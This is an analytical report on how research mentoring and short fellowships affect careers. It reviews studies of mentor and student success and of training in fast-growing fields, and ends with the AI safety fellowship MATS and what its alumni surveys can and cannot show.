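Boot camps teach skills to whole groups, whereas most research fellowships give each participant a mentor. A mentor may teach practical skills, such as how to run an experiment or fix a faulty analysis, and judgement about which problems are worth working on. Mentors also have a reputation and contacts, so a joint paper or a recommendation can get a newcomer noticed. Some can offer a job in their own group. If contacts matter most, a few introductions might help as much as months of supervision, but judgement probably takes longer to pass on.

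One person need not provide all four. In *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026) studied researchers with NIH career development awards. The researchers tended to link their publications and grants to research mentors, and career benefits to other people who coached them, introduced them to others or spoke up for them. These findings are based on self-reports from people who had already won a competitive award.

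*Becoming Biomedical Faculty* (Hijara, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on 393 interviews with 40 people who became biomedical faculty. Some had found a second mentor to help with grant applications because the first lacked experience. Nearly all had worked very independently during their training, and many said their supervisors had encouraged or restricted that independence. One man with a very busy supervisor thought the struggle had been good for him. But the sample includes only people who succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who gave up under an equally busy supervisor.

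### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. It matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records up to the year of the prize, based on 11 traits including citations, number of students and university rank. Ma and colleagues reasoned that mentors with similar records should have attracted equally good students, so any later difference between the students would reflect an ability in the mentor that only the prize revealed.

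Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjustment for other traits of the mentor and student, these figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. They are odds ratios, but both outcomes are probably rare enough that the ratios of probabilities would be similar.

Ma and colleagues think these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem or answer a reviewer. The students' first jobs were at equally prestigious universities, so a better first job does not explain the gap. The most successful students tended to work on different topics from their mentors, which suggests they had learned something more general than how to continue the mentor's project.

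However, the study matched the mentors and not the students. A student who could tell which of two equally cited professors had the better ideas might well have become an excellent scientist anyway. For about ten years after graduating, students of the future prizewinners also had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the other students. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because an early lead normally grows. The gap could also mean that future prizewinners attracted people who preferred slower, riskier problems.

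Reputation may also explain part of the result. Members of the National Academy elect new members, and students whose mentor was a member had about 2.1 times the odds of joining, after adjustment. This is a stronger association than the 1.4 for having a future prizewinner as a mentor.

The study also found that successful students had written a smaller share of their papers with their mentors. This is weak evidence for encouraging independence, because the share covers the student's whole career. A student who writes every paper with her mentor during her PhD will have a share of 100% if she then leaves research, but less than half if she goes on to run a laboratory for 30 years.

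### One paper with a leading scientist

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) looked at briefer contact in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*. They studied 22,601 scientists with careers of at least 20 years, and checked whether each had published with a leading scientist (one of the most-cited 5% in the field) in the first three years. Among those whose early records were not outstanding in any respect, 27.2% of scientists with a leading co-author were leading scientists themselves by year 20, compared with 15.7% of the others.

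The researchers then paired 4,875 scientists who had a leading co-author with 4,875 who did not, matching them on early papers, early citations and the prestige of their institutions. Those with a leading co-author received 18 to 37% more citations over 20 years than their matches, depending on the field. They also later published with more leading scientists, as we would expect if the first paper had brought them contacts.

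The effect on becoming a leading scientist looks much smaller after adjustment, with odds ratios of 1.14 to 1.19. These would raise the chance from 15.7% to about 18%, a gain of about 2 percentage points instead of the original 11.5. Li and colleagues favour the view that the collaboration itself helped, but concede that leading scientists may simply attract the best students. However, the adjustment may hide some of the benefit, because the early citations used for matching include those to the joint paper. The study can't show whether a leading co-author helps people stay in research, because everyone in it stayed for 20 years.

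### Learning from two mentors

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers in the life sciences, mostly neuroscientists. Each had trained under one mentor for a doctorate and another during a postdoc, a temporary research post after the PhD. About 40% later trained someone else, which Liénard and colleagues took as a sign of having found an independent research position. The team measured how similar people's work was by comparing the wording of their abstracts.

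Trainees were more likely to reach independence if their two mentors worked on different things and their own research resembled both. They may have succeeded by combining ideas or techniques that few other people knew. But two mentors in different fields also know more people between them, and a trainee who can combine two fields may already have been unusually able.

*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) found that variety also carries a risk. Among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, those with several PhD supervisors did better than those with one. But when the supervisors had different expertise, students were more likely to train many people and also more likely to train nobody. Liénard and colleagues would have missed some of these failures, because everyone in their sample had already reached a postdoc.

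Liénard and colleagues also found that the postdoctoral mentor predicted a trainee's success better than the doctoral mentor did. The postdoctoral mentor may be more useful when a trainee is applying for permanent jobs. But postdoctoral mentors can also choose trainees better, since they recruit people who have already completed a doctorate.

### Good mentors choose good students

None of these studies fully separates the effect of what mentors do from the effect of whom they choose, because matching students on their early records removes only part of the selection effect. Students also choose their mentors, and the most determined may try harder to find a good one.

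People with mentors do only slightly better on average, even before adjusting for selection. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies, which found that mentoring had a correlation of 0.19 with academic success and −0.11 with dropping out. If half of all students had mentors and half dropped out, a correlation of −0.11 would mean that 44.5% of mentored students dropped out, compared with 55.5% of the rest. These are averages, so mentors could still differ greatly in their effects.

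*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) studied about 8,000 people with economics PhDs from eight elite American universities. Students whose advisers published a lot went on to publish more themselves. To test for selection, the paper also checked whether a university's graduates did better on average in periods when it had more of these advisers. If such advisers only attract the best students in their department, hiring another one changes who advises those students but not the department's average. The evidence for an effect was much weaker in this test, so selection probably explains a good deal of the original pattern. The remaining evidence was strongest for the adviser's own research output.

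A stronger design uses the sudden loss of mentors for reasons unrelated to their students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. In 1933 and 1934, German universities lost 18% of their mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost none. The paper follows 690 students who finished mathematics PhDs between 1923 and 1938, and compares the change in students' outcomes at departments that lost professors with the change elsewhere. It measures a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors.

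| Outcome | All students | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in department quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and they are better evidence of causation than any of the matched comparisons. But the method assumes that strong students did not start avoiding the departments that had lost staff. They could have done so, since the average student changed university about once.

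The estimates also describe whole departments, not individual mentors. Students at Göttingen lost lecturers and possible referees, and some also lost their supervisor. According to Times Higher Education, careers suffered most among students with highly cited supervisors, which suggests that the individual mentor mattered. But losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis is disruptive in itself, so these students may have done worse than if they had started with a less distinguished one.

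*Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the dismissals, found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect established professors' output, though the quality of their co-authors did. Its explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it. If so, introductions may be especially useful to newcomers.

Deaths provide a similar test, although the best-known results concern collaborators, not students. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* found that after an eminent life scientist died young, collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leaders. A leading mentor's protection may therefore help a student partly by putting other researchers at a disadvantage, and a funder should not count that part of the benefit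 as a gain for the field.

### How many students one mentor can guide

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) counted the PhD students later trained by 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It compared these counts with those expected if mentors made no difference, estimated by repeatedly shuffling the links between mentors and students. Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students over their careers trained 37% more students than expected. Among those whose mentors trained ten or more, mathematicians taught early in the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, while those taught in the last third trained 31% fewer.

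Perhaps busy mentors spend less time on each student as their careers advance. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that ambitious students may seek out future stars early and avoid them later. The number of students someone trains is an odd measure of success, though in this sample it rose with the number of papers published.

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used the same general approach on a larger sample of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. It defined a student's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years before or after. In the 1990s, students from the largest quarter of groups were 30 to 40% less likely to train anyone themselves than students from the smallest quarter. If half of the small-group students trained someone, only 30 to 35% of the big-group students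 would have. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that the published version found a gap of 38 to 48% for the 1980s to 1995.

Among students who stayed in academia, those from big groups went on to have more citations and more students of their own than those from small groups. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern at universities of differing prestige. The 2022 version links the pattern to mentors' attention. In big groups, the students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, while in small groups there was little difference. But a busy professor may also choose to write papers with the most promising students.

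Missing records may explain part of the gap, because the data come from a website where users enter who trained whom. Suppose a professor had ten students, and only the three who stayed in academia entered their details. The website would show a group of three with a 100% success rate. A colleague with the same results and a complete record would have a group of ten with a 30% success rate. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that missing records could distort group sizes, but they think their adjustments reduce the problem.

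Liénard and colleagues used the same website and found the opposite. A trainee's odds of independence were 8.9% higher for each extra person their postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, which is about the difference between a 40% and a 42% chance. The findings most likely conflict because this sample excluded anyone who had left a big group before reaching a postdoc. In Ma and colleagues' study of prizewinners, by contrast, students did worse if their mentors had more students.

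Angrist and Diederichs found no sign of crowding in economics PhD programs. When universities trained more PhD students, total publications by graduates rose in proportion. If supervision had been scarce, publications per graduate should have fallen. However, the departments were wealthy, and a minority of professors did most of the advising.

None of these studies measured how many hours mentors spent with students. Nature (2025) recommends short, regular check-ins to catch small problems early. This is sensible advice, but the research does not establish how often mentors and students should meet or how many students are too many for one mentor.

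### A mentor for three months

A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year for five years, gets 225 hours of guidance, while a fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week for 12 weeks gets 12 hours. The size of a doctoral mentor's effect is therefore weak evidence of the size of a fellowship mentor's.

The four kinds of help also take different amounts of time. Twelve weeks may be enough to learn a technique, though a fellow could often learn it from someone less senior. Judgement about which problems to work on is harder to acquire, because a researcher has to choose a question, see how it turns out and choose again. A short project may allow only one attempt. Short programmes are best suited to providing contacts and jobs. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months can write a useful reference or hire the person, though the fellow may only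 displace an equally good applicant.

Liénard and colleagues support the common advice to look at a mentor's past students before choosing, but this record is a poor guide when the mentor has had only a few fellows. Suppose every fellow has an 80% chance of staying in research, whoever the mentor is. Among mentors with five fellows each, about 33% would see all five stay, and about 26% would see three or fewer stay. Luck alone would make the first group look excellent and the second mediocre.

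Only random assignment would fully separate good mentoring from good selection. Ma and colleagues call it impossible in practice because a bad match could harm a student's career. The risk is smaller in a three-month fellowship, especially if organisers draw lots only among matches that both mentor and fellow would be happy with. Waldinger cites work by Carrell and West on undergraduates who were randomly assigned to professors. Students of more senior and experienced professors did worse in the course but better in later mathematics and science courses. Fellows' results at the end of a programme may likewise be a poor guide to what their mentors taught them.

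Even if fellows were randomly assigned to mentors, most mentors would have too few fellows to be ranked reliably. Testing the effect of mentoring time would be more practical. A program could give a randomly chosen half of its fellows a second meeting each week, then check a few years later how many in each half were still doing research.

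## Training people for fields that grow quickly

Whether a fellow is still in research after a few years depends on the job market as well as the mentor. When a field is adding posts quickly, employers may hire almost anyone with some training, so even a mediocre programme will have a high persistence rate. That rate may be low for a good programme if growth then stops. AI safety is young and growing, so this section looks at training in earlier booms, starting with a summer course in a field that barely existed.

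### Three weeks of bacterial viruses

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, studied them because they are among the simplest things that reproduce. Salvador Luria said that when he and Delbrück met in 1940, they were "probably the only two people" interested in phages from the standpoint of molecular biology, according to a memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

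In July 1945 Delbrück taught the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. It lasted three weeks. Students alternated between nine half-days of experiments and nine half-days of working through their results (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1945). They grew phages, counted them, isolated bacteria that had become resistant, and measured how long a virus takes to multiply inside a cell and how many copies come out. Applicants had to pass a test on exponential functions, elementary calculus and multiplying large numbers.

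Only six students enrolled that summer. Four already had doctorates, including a professor of bacteriology, and just one was listed as a graduate student. The course therefore mainly moved working scientists into a new subject, which is easier than turning a beginner into a researcher. Several of the six stayed afterwards to do small research projects.

The course ran every summer for 26 years and taught well over 400 people. The physicists Leo Szilard and Seymour Benzer took it in 1947 and 1948, and Benzer later used phages to map the inside of a gene. Of about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. That is 23%, but that counts only those who entered one field. Many of the other 100 presumably carried on with research in their own subjects.

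There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 would have worked on phages without the course. A biologist picked at random in 1945 would almost certainly not have, but anyone who gave up three weeks of summer to study phages was already interested. The memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed that interest.

Delbrück also recruited in other ways. In 1944 he persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven viruses so they could compare results. He started annual phage meetings, which grew from eight people in 1947 to hundreds. His laboratory at the California Institute of Technology attracted physicists and biologists, which the National Academy of Sciences memoir attributes partly to his charisma. The course probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of these other efforts.

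Pollock (2004), in *Talking Science*, says the course trained many of the leaders of molecular genetics in the 1950s. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, argues that the course and its successors spread new experimental methods to laboratories around the world, and so helped to create molecular biology. However, Pollock was describing the laboratory's archive, and the laboratory's press published Maloy's article. Some historians have also complained that molecular biologists tend to turn their founders into heroes.

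Maloy's claim about methods is easier to believe than a claim about careers. In 1945 very few people knew how to do these experiments, so a scientist who wanted to learn them had few alternatives to the course. The boot camps that Feldon and colleagues studied were in some cases nearly as long as the course, but they taught skills a PhD student would soon pick up anyway.

### A year at Google

In October 2015 Google launched a 12-month residency for people who wanted to do machine learning research. The first 27 residents arrived in June 2016. According to Dean and Phillips (2017), in *Google Brain Residency Program*, some were new graduates, with anything from a bachelor's degree to a PhD, and others had spent years in industry. Their backgrounds included physics, biology and neuroscience.

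According to a later programme page from Google, residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes, then did a one-week project. After that, they chose longer projects from a list or proposed their own, and could have more than one mentor at a time. Colin Raffel, one of the first residents, compared the residency to a year of a PhD without the classes. In *my year at brain*, he writes that residents could easily run experiments on dozens or hundreds of processors, far more than most university students could use.

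*The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), written by two alumni, reports that the first class had published more than 30 papers by the end of the year. It says that "many" residents took full-time jobs with the same team and that others started PhDs at universities such as Stanford and Oxford, but gives no numbers. The next class had 35 people. By 2019 there were nearly 100 residents in nine locations, and *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) still says only that "many" had become full-time researchers at Google.

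No systematic follow-up of the residents seems to exist. At least three stayed in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left the AI company Thinking Machines for OpenAI, nearly ten years after they joined the first class. But journalists write about prominent people, so their careers are weak evidence about the other 24. The list of papers in Dean and Phillips's post names at least 15 residents, and an evaluator could look up most of them in an afternoon.

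Even a complete list of what residents did next would not show what they would have done without the residency. Raffel had just finished a PhD on machine learning for music and had been planning a postdoc. He stayed at Google as a research scientist, but he would very probably have stayed in research without the residency. Another resident, Melody Guan, had studied statistics, physics and chemistry and had planned to do a PhD in statistics. She says the year led her to choose computer science instead, so the residency seems to have changed her field, but she was already heading for a research degree.

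Other companies copied the idea. Intel, Uber and Facebook were running year-long residencies by 2018, according to Synced (2018), and Microsoft had a similar programme. Few of these programmes lasted. Uber closed its AI research laboratory in 2020. The last intake listed on Meta's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program* page was in autumn 2023, and according to the page, the programme does not convert into a full-time job.

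Google has also ended its residency, apparently without a public explanation. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* offers 12 to 24 weeks of research, but only to people enrolled in a degree, which excludes many of the outsiders the residency was meant to attract. According to a Google advertisement for 2026, bachelor's and master's students cannot move directly from the role into a permanent job. OpenAI still takes newcomers for six months and says it may consider some of them for full-time posts.

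Companies plausibly started residencies because they could not find enough machine learning researchers, and lost interest once universities were producing more of them. If so, the first 27 residents had unusually good prospects, because they were joining an expanding team that had created the programme partly to fill its own jobs. A class of 100 would have needed nearly four times as many vacancies to do equally well.

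### American biomedicine after the budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from just under $14 billion to about $27 billion. NIH pays for much of the biomedical research at American universities, so the increase brought rapid growth to the whole profession.

In *Trends in the Early Careers of Life Scientists* (1998), a National Research Council committee advised universities not to expand their PhD programmes in the life sciences, and to start new ones only in rare circumstances. The number of life-science PhDs awarded each year had grown by 42% between 1987 and 1996, and jobs had not kept up. The share of life scientists who had not found a permanent full-time position five or six years after their PhD rose from 11% in 1973 to 38% in 1995.

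Universities had little reason to follow this advice once the money arrived. Graduate students and postdocs do most of the work in a biomedical laboratory, and professors often pay them from grants. A professor with a new grant therefore needs more trainees right away, whether or not permanent posts will exist for them later. Universities also put up new buildings and hired researchers whose salaries depended on winning further grants.

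After 2003 the budget stopped keeping up with inflation. More scientists were competing for the money, and the share of research project applications that NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Many trainees who had started during the boom had yet to look for permanent posts. For example, a student who started a six-year PhD in 2001 finished in 2007 and might have looked for a permanent post in 2011 or later.

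*Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* also describes how the number of doctoral students grew greatly while the number of tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent university job, grew less. In 2012 a working group advising the NIH director reported that about 26% of American-trained biomedical PhDs held tenured or tenure-track posts, down from about 34% in 1993.

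The number of professors can rise even as their share of PhD holders falls. If the number of PhD holders grows by 40%, 26% of the larger group is slightly more people than 34% of the smaller one. Many of those who were not professors had good research jobs in industry. Prospects were also getting worse well before the doubling, so the boom and its end can explain only part of the decline. The men who trained at NIH around 1970 were luckier because medical schools kept expanding for decades after they finished.

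### What happens when hiring stops growing

A growing field has two kinds of vacancy: new posts and replacements for people who leave. If a field has *N* posts, grows by a fraction *g* over some period and loses a fraction *a* of its staff, then:

vacancies = *N* × (*g* + *a*)

Suppose a field starts with 100 posts and doubles in size every two years, and 10% of its researchers leave in each two-year period. Training programmes grow as fast as the field. After six years the field stops growing, but the programmes keep admitting as many people as before.

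| Years | Posts at the start | New posts | Replacements | Vacancies | People trained | Share who can get a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 125 | 88% |
| 3–4 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 220 | 250 | 88% |
| 5–6 | 400 | 400 | 40 | 440 | 500 | 88% |
| 7–8 | 800 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 500 | 16% |

In years 7 and 8 there are only 80 posts for 500 people, because most of the earlier vacancies came from growth, which has now stopped. This happens even though nobody has lost a job, the field is larger than ever and the training is just as good. Competition increases in years 9 and 10, because some of the 420 who missed out will still be applying alongside the next 500.

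Even a slowdown in growth can leave trainees without posts. If the field grew by 25% in years 7 and 8 instead of 100%, there would be 200 new posts and 80 replacements, enough for 56% of the trainees. If programmes kept doubling their intake, to 1,000 people, there would be posts for only 28% of trainees.

The calculation assumes that trainees fill every vacancy, which is optimistic because experienced people from other fields apply too. It also leaves out posts that employers create because good candidates are available. But people may be slower to leave when jobs are scarce, which would reduce the number of replacements.

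Shorter training programmes can respond more quickly to changes in hiring. A three-month fellowship can cut its next intake when hiring slows, while a university admitting PhD students has to guess what the job market will be like in six or more years. But a fellowship's organisers will misjudge how many people to admit if they rely on alumni figures from the boom.

### Career length in growing and crowded fields

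In *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018), Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh tracked scientists who published in the main journals of astronomy, ecology and robotics. They grouped the scientists by when they first published and measured how long it took for half of each group to disappear from those journals. It took 35 years for those who started in the 1960s and about five for those who started in the 2010s. The share who were never the lead author of a paper during their careers rose from 25% to 60%.

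*TeamTree analysis* (2021), a study of research on biological clocks, found that most authors had published in only one year, even though the field was growing strongly. This is what we would expect if the number of trainees grew faster than the number of permanent posts, but it doesn't directly measure failed careers. Someone who moves to a company, or into a neighbouring subject with its own journals, counts as having left. Research teams have also grown, so a student or technician who would once have received no credit may now appear on a single paper.

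The figure for the 2010s is also based on only a few years of follow-up. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) finds that researchers in the youngest groups were the most likely to stop publishing, and suggests that the growth of temporary jobs may be the reason. But it notes that some people counted as having left in its final years of data will publish again.

Estimates of how many scientists stop publishing depend heavily on definitions. In that study, 120,366 of the 137,715 men who began publishing in 2000 were still active five years later, so only 13% had stopped. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) looked at scientists in 38 countries who also started in 2000, and found that about a third had stopped publishing after five years, half after ten and two-thirds after 19. Men were somewhat less likely to leave than women, but that difference is far too small to explain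 the gap between the two studies. The studies must differ in whom they count as a scientist or in what they count as stopping.

Job records suggest higher retention than publication records do. Twelve years after finishing a PhD in the United States, 65% of astronomers had long-term positions in the field, 27% had left and 8% were still in temporary posts, according to *Gender and the Career Outcomes of PhD Astronomers in the United States* (2019). These figures exclude the many people who leave before finishing a PhD.

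In the study of American doctorates, the share of PhD holders who published fell in astrophysics, economics and psychology, stayed about the same in chemistry and rose in genetics. It is therefore risky to apply a career length from astronomy or robotics to another field. In Japanese astronomy, about 500 people a year have recently started or resumed publishing, but *Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996-2025* (2026) cautions against treating this steady inflow as evidence of stable careers.

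### Why alumni figures from a boom mislead

Portugal provides a good example of how early success can hide a later decline. *Obtaining a PhD in Portugal* checked how many PhD holders were working in the country's research institutions at various times after their degree:

| Years since the PhD | Share found in Portuguese research institutions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |

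Five years after the PhD, 75% of the earliest graduates were in research institutions, compared with about 50% of later groups. Only the earliest graduates had reached 20 years after the PhD by 2020, which is why people seem to be returning to research as they get older. The true decline between groups could be smaller, because some of the people the study could not find may have been doing research abroad.

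A fellowship that reports one placement rate for all its alumni can make the same mistake. In the invented field above, 770 of the 875 people trained in the first six years got posts, or 88%. Adding the 500 from years 7 and 8, of whom 80 got posts, lowers the overall rate only to 62%. An applicant who reads that 62% of alumni found research jobs would not know that only 16% of the latest group did. The earlier alumni will keep the overall rate high for years, because they already have jobs.

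Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants from the same year avoids part of this problem, since both groups face the same job market. But the result might not apply to a later year. During a boom, near-misses may find research jobs almost as easily as fellows, which would make the fellowship's effect look small. In a slump, the fellowship could make a bigger difference to who gets hired.

In a hiring slump, most fellows who get posts take them from other applicants, so the field gains only if the fellows are better at the job. When employers can't fill their vacancies, an extra trained person adds to the number of researchers. A funder therefore needs to know how many fellows in each group found posts and how many posts went unfilled in the year the group finished.

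## MATS: what is known about its alumni

MATS has trained people during a boom of this kind. Its first programme, in late 2021, had five participants, and by August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. It has surveyed its alumni several times but has never surveyed a comparison group.

Ryan Kidd, one of the first five participants and now co-executive director of MATS, described its early days in an interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*. The organisers picked the five from a Cambridge course on AI safety. The participants spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group, then two months on research projects. The first mentor was Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic. As MATS grew, it set up a committee to choose mentors, made up of the experts whom its funder, Coefficient Giving, would have consulted anyway. Kidd said the funder liked this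 system and gave MATS more money over time.

### Twelve weeks, and usually longer

MATS held its first autumn cohort in 2026, lasting ten weeks, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. The next cohort will run for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows do a research project with a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a non-profit such as Redwood Research. A research manager checks in regularly, helps when a project stalls and can give career advice. Fellows usually write a research plan early on and present a poster at the end, according to MATS (2026).

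The stipend is $6,400 a month, or about $19,200 for the 12 weeks, and MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, still lists $1,250 a week, or $15,000 in total. That was the stipend for summer 2026, so the page is probably out of date.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and MATS made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5 or 6%. In an older comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15%.

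In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of fellows continue from the 12-week main programme into an extension of 6 to 12 months, in which they work more independently. The extension now pays $7,680 a month. Someone who takes the full 12 months spends about 15 months in the programme and receives about $111,000 in stipends. Because most alumni also did an extension, their results can't show what the 12 weeks would achieve alone.

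### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies that it contacted about 157 people. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%.

About 56 respondents (78%) were doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, or related safety work. Around 35 of them had jobs or internships, and the other 21 were working independently. One respondent was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni who were also working on capabilities replied too late for MATS to count them.

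Depending on how many of the 85 or so people who did not reply were doing alignment work, the true share could be anywhere from 36% (56 out of 157) to 90% (141 out of 157). Neither extreme is likely, even if people who had left the field were less inclined to reply. For the true share to be 75%, about 73% of those who did not reply would have to have been in the field, slightly below the rate among those who did.

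The independent researchers, who made up more than a third of those doing alignment work, are also hard to classify. Some may have a grant and a clear project, as a funder would hope, while others may be between jobs. One alumnus found living on short-term grants too stressful, and another called independent research gruelling and lonely. If we count only people with jobs or internships, the share of respondents doing alignment work falls to 49%, and the possible range for all alumni becomes 22% to 76%.

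The survey also mixed people who had finished less than a year earlier with others who had finished about two years earlier, so it doesn't give a persistence rate for any particular time after finishing. Some of the most recent alumni may still have been looking for work.

### Five months after the extension

MATS later followed up the 36 people in its four-month extension from April to July 2024. It had accepted 72% of applicants, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they could find funding. Their mentors wanted them to continue, so they should have had better prospects than the average fellow.

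About five months after the extension, 18 of them replied. Eleven (61%) were working on AI safety full-time, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) were not working on it. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs and three were unemployed. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. The share working at established safety organisations is unclear, because MATS gives it as 6% in its summary and about 17% in the main text.

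The table shows how much the results depend on the definition and on the people who did not reply.

| Group and definition | Share of respondents | If no non-respondent qualified | If every non-respondent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey: job, internship or independent alignment research | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| 2024 survey: job or internship only | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Extension: full-time AI safety work | 61% | 31% | 81% |
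| Extension: any AI safety work | 83% | 42% | 92% |

Most people finishing the extension wanted to work at an existing organisation, many of them at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI systems). MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and did. One person did join one, but in a technical job unrelated to safety. Fellows who wanted to do a PhD or start an organisation had more success, though there were only two clear cases for PhDs and one for starting an organisation.

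MATS treated the three unemployed alumni as partly its own failure, and planned to offer more career coaching and encourage people to make backup plans. It also acknowledged that there were more interested researchers than safety jobs. Coaching can help a fellow compete for those jobs, but it won't create many new ones. Five months is a short time to find a research post, so some of the three may have found work soon afterwards.

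### The latest figures

After the 2024 survey, MATS said that it was separately tracing where each alumnus worked, since most of this information is public. That should give a better figure than a survey that fewer than half of alumni answered. MATS now says on its application page that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. But it doesn't say how many people that percentage is based on, or how it counts independent researchers, PhD students and alumni it couldn't trace.

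In 2025 the equivalent figure was 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025. Adding the people who finished in 2025 seems to have lowered it, and a drop of 5 points in the overall rate implies a larger one among the newcomers. Suppose they make up a third of the total and 80% of the older alumni are still in the field. The rate among the newcomers would then be 65%:

(75 − 80 × 2/3) / (1/3) = 65

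Jobs may have become harder to get, or recent alumni may need more time to find them. Some older alumni may also have left the field, and MATS may have rounded both figures. MATS could settle the question by publishing a rate for each cohort, measured the same length of time after its fellows finish, such as 18 months.

A survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, but the available summary is unreliable. *Where do MATS alumni go?* is on an analysis site dated May 2026 and has no named author. Its table of outcomes lists about 101 of 106 respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and about 86 as working at a frontier lab. That much overlap is hard to believe, even though someone on a safety team at Anthropic might reasonably count as both. All four respondents from the 2024 extension appear as frontier-lab employees, although MATS had found only one frontier-lab employee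 among the 18 people who replied to its follow-up. All 18 people in the extension after the summer 2025 programme also appear as frontier-lab employees, when most of them should still have been fellows.

A coding error seems the most likely explanation. MATS's pages confirm that a large majority of alumni work in AI safety but don't confirm these employer figures, so the figures are not a reliable way to judge how many fellows get jobs at leading AI companies.

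### What alumni say helped

The same summary lists the ways in which respondents thought MATS had helped them. They could evidently choose more than one.

| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

More people in this table named skills than anything else, but the commentary beside it puts contacts and résumés first and describes skills as a less common answer. The difference between skills and résumés is too small to matter. The 2024 survey somewhat supports the table's order. Among alumni who had got past the first round of interviews for a job, 49% said MATS had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. Only 8% said it had not helped them progress.

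The distinction matters because a skill makes someone a better researcher, whereas a reference may only help them get a job ahead of an equally good applicant. But references can also benefit the field. Employers struggle to judge people with little experience, and a good reference may persuade them to fill a job they would otherwise leave empty.

Alumni valued the other fellows at least as much as they valued their mentors. In the 2024 survey, 82% said that their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Of those surveyed, 63% had met a research collaborator, and 15% had made no useful connections of the kinds MATS asked about. In a different survey by MATS Research, 61% of fellows credited their mentor with at least half of the programme's value. Fellows can value both highly, so these results are compatible, but they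 don't show whether MATS should spend extra money on more mentoring or on bringing more fellows together.

According to the 2024 survey, the less helpful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. This is some evidence that mentoring time matters, though mentors may also make more time for fellows they enjoy working with.

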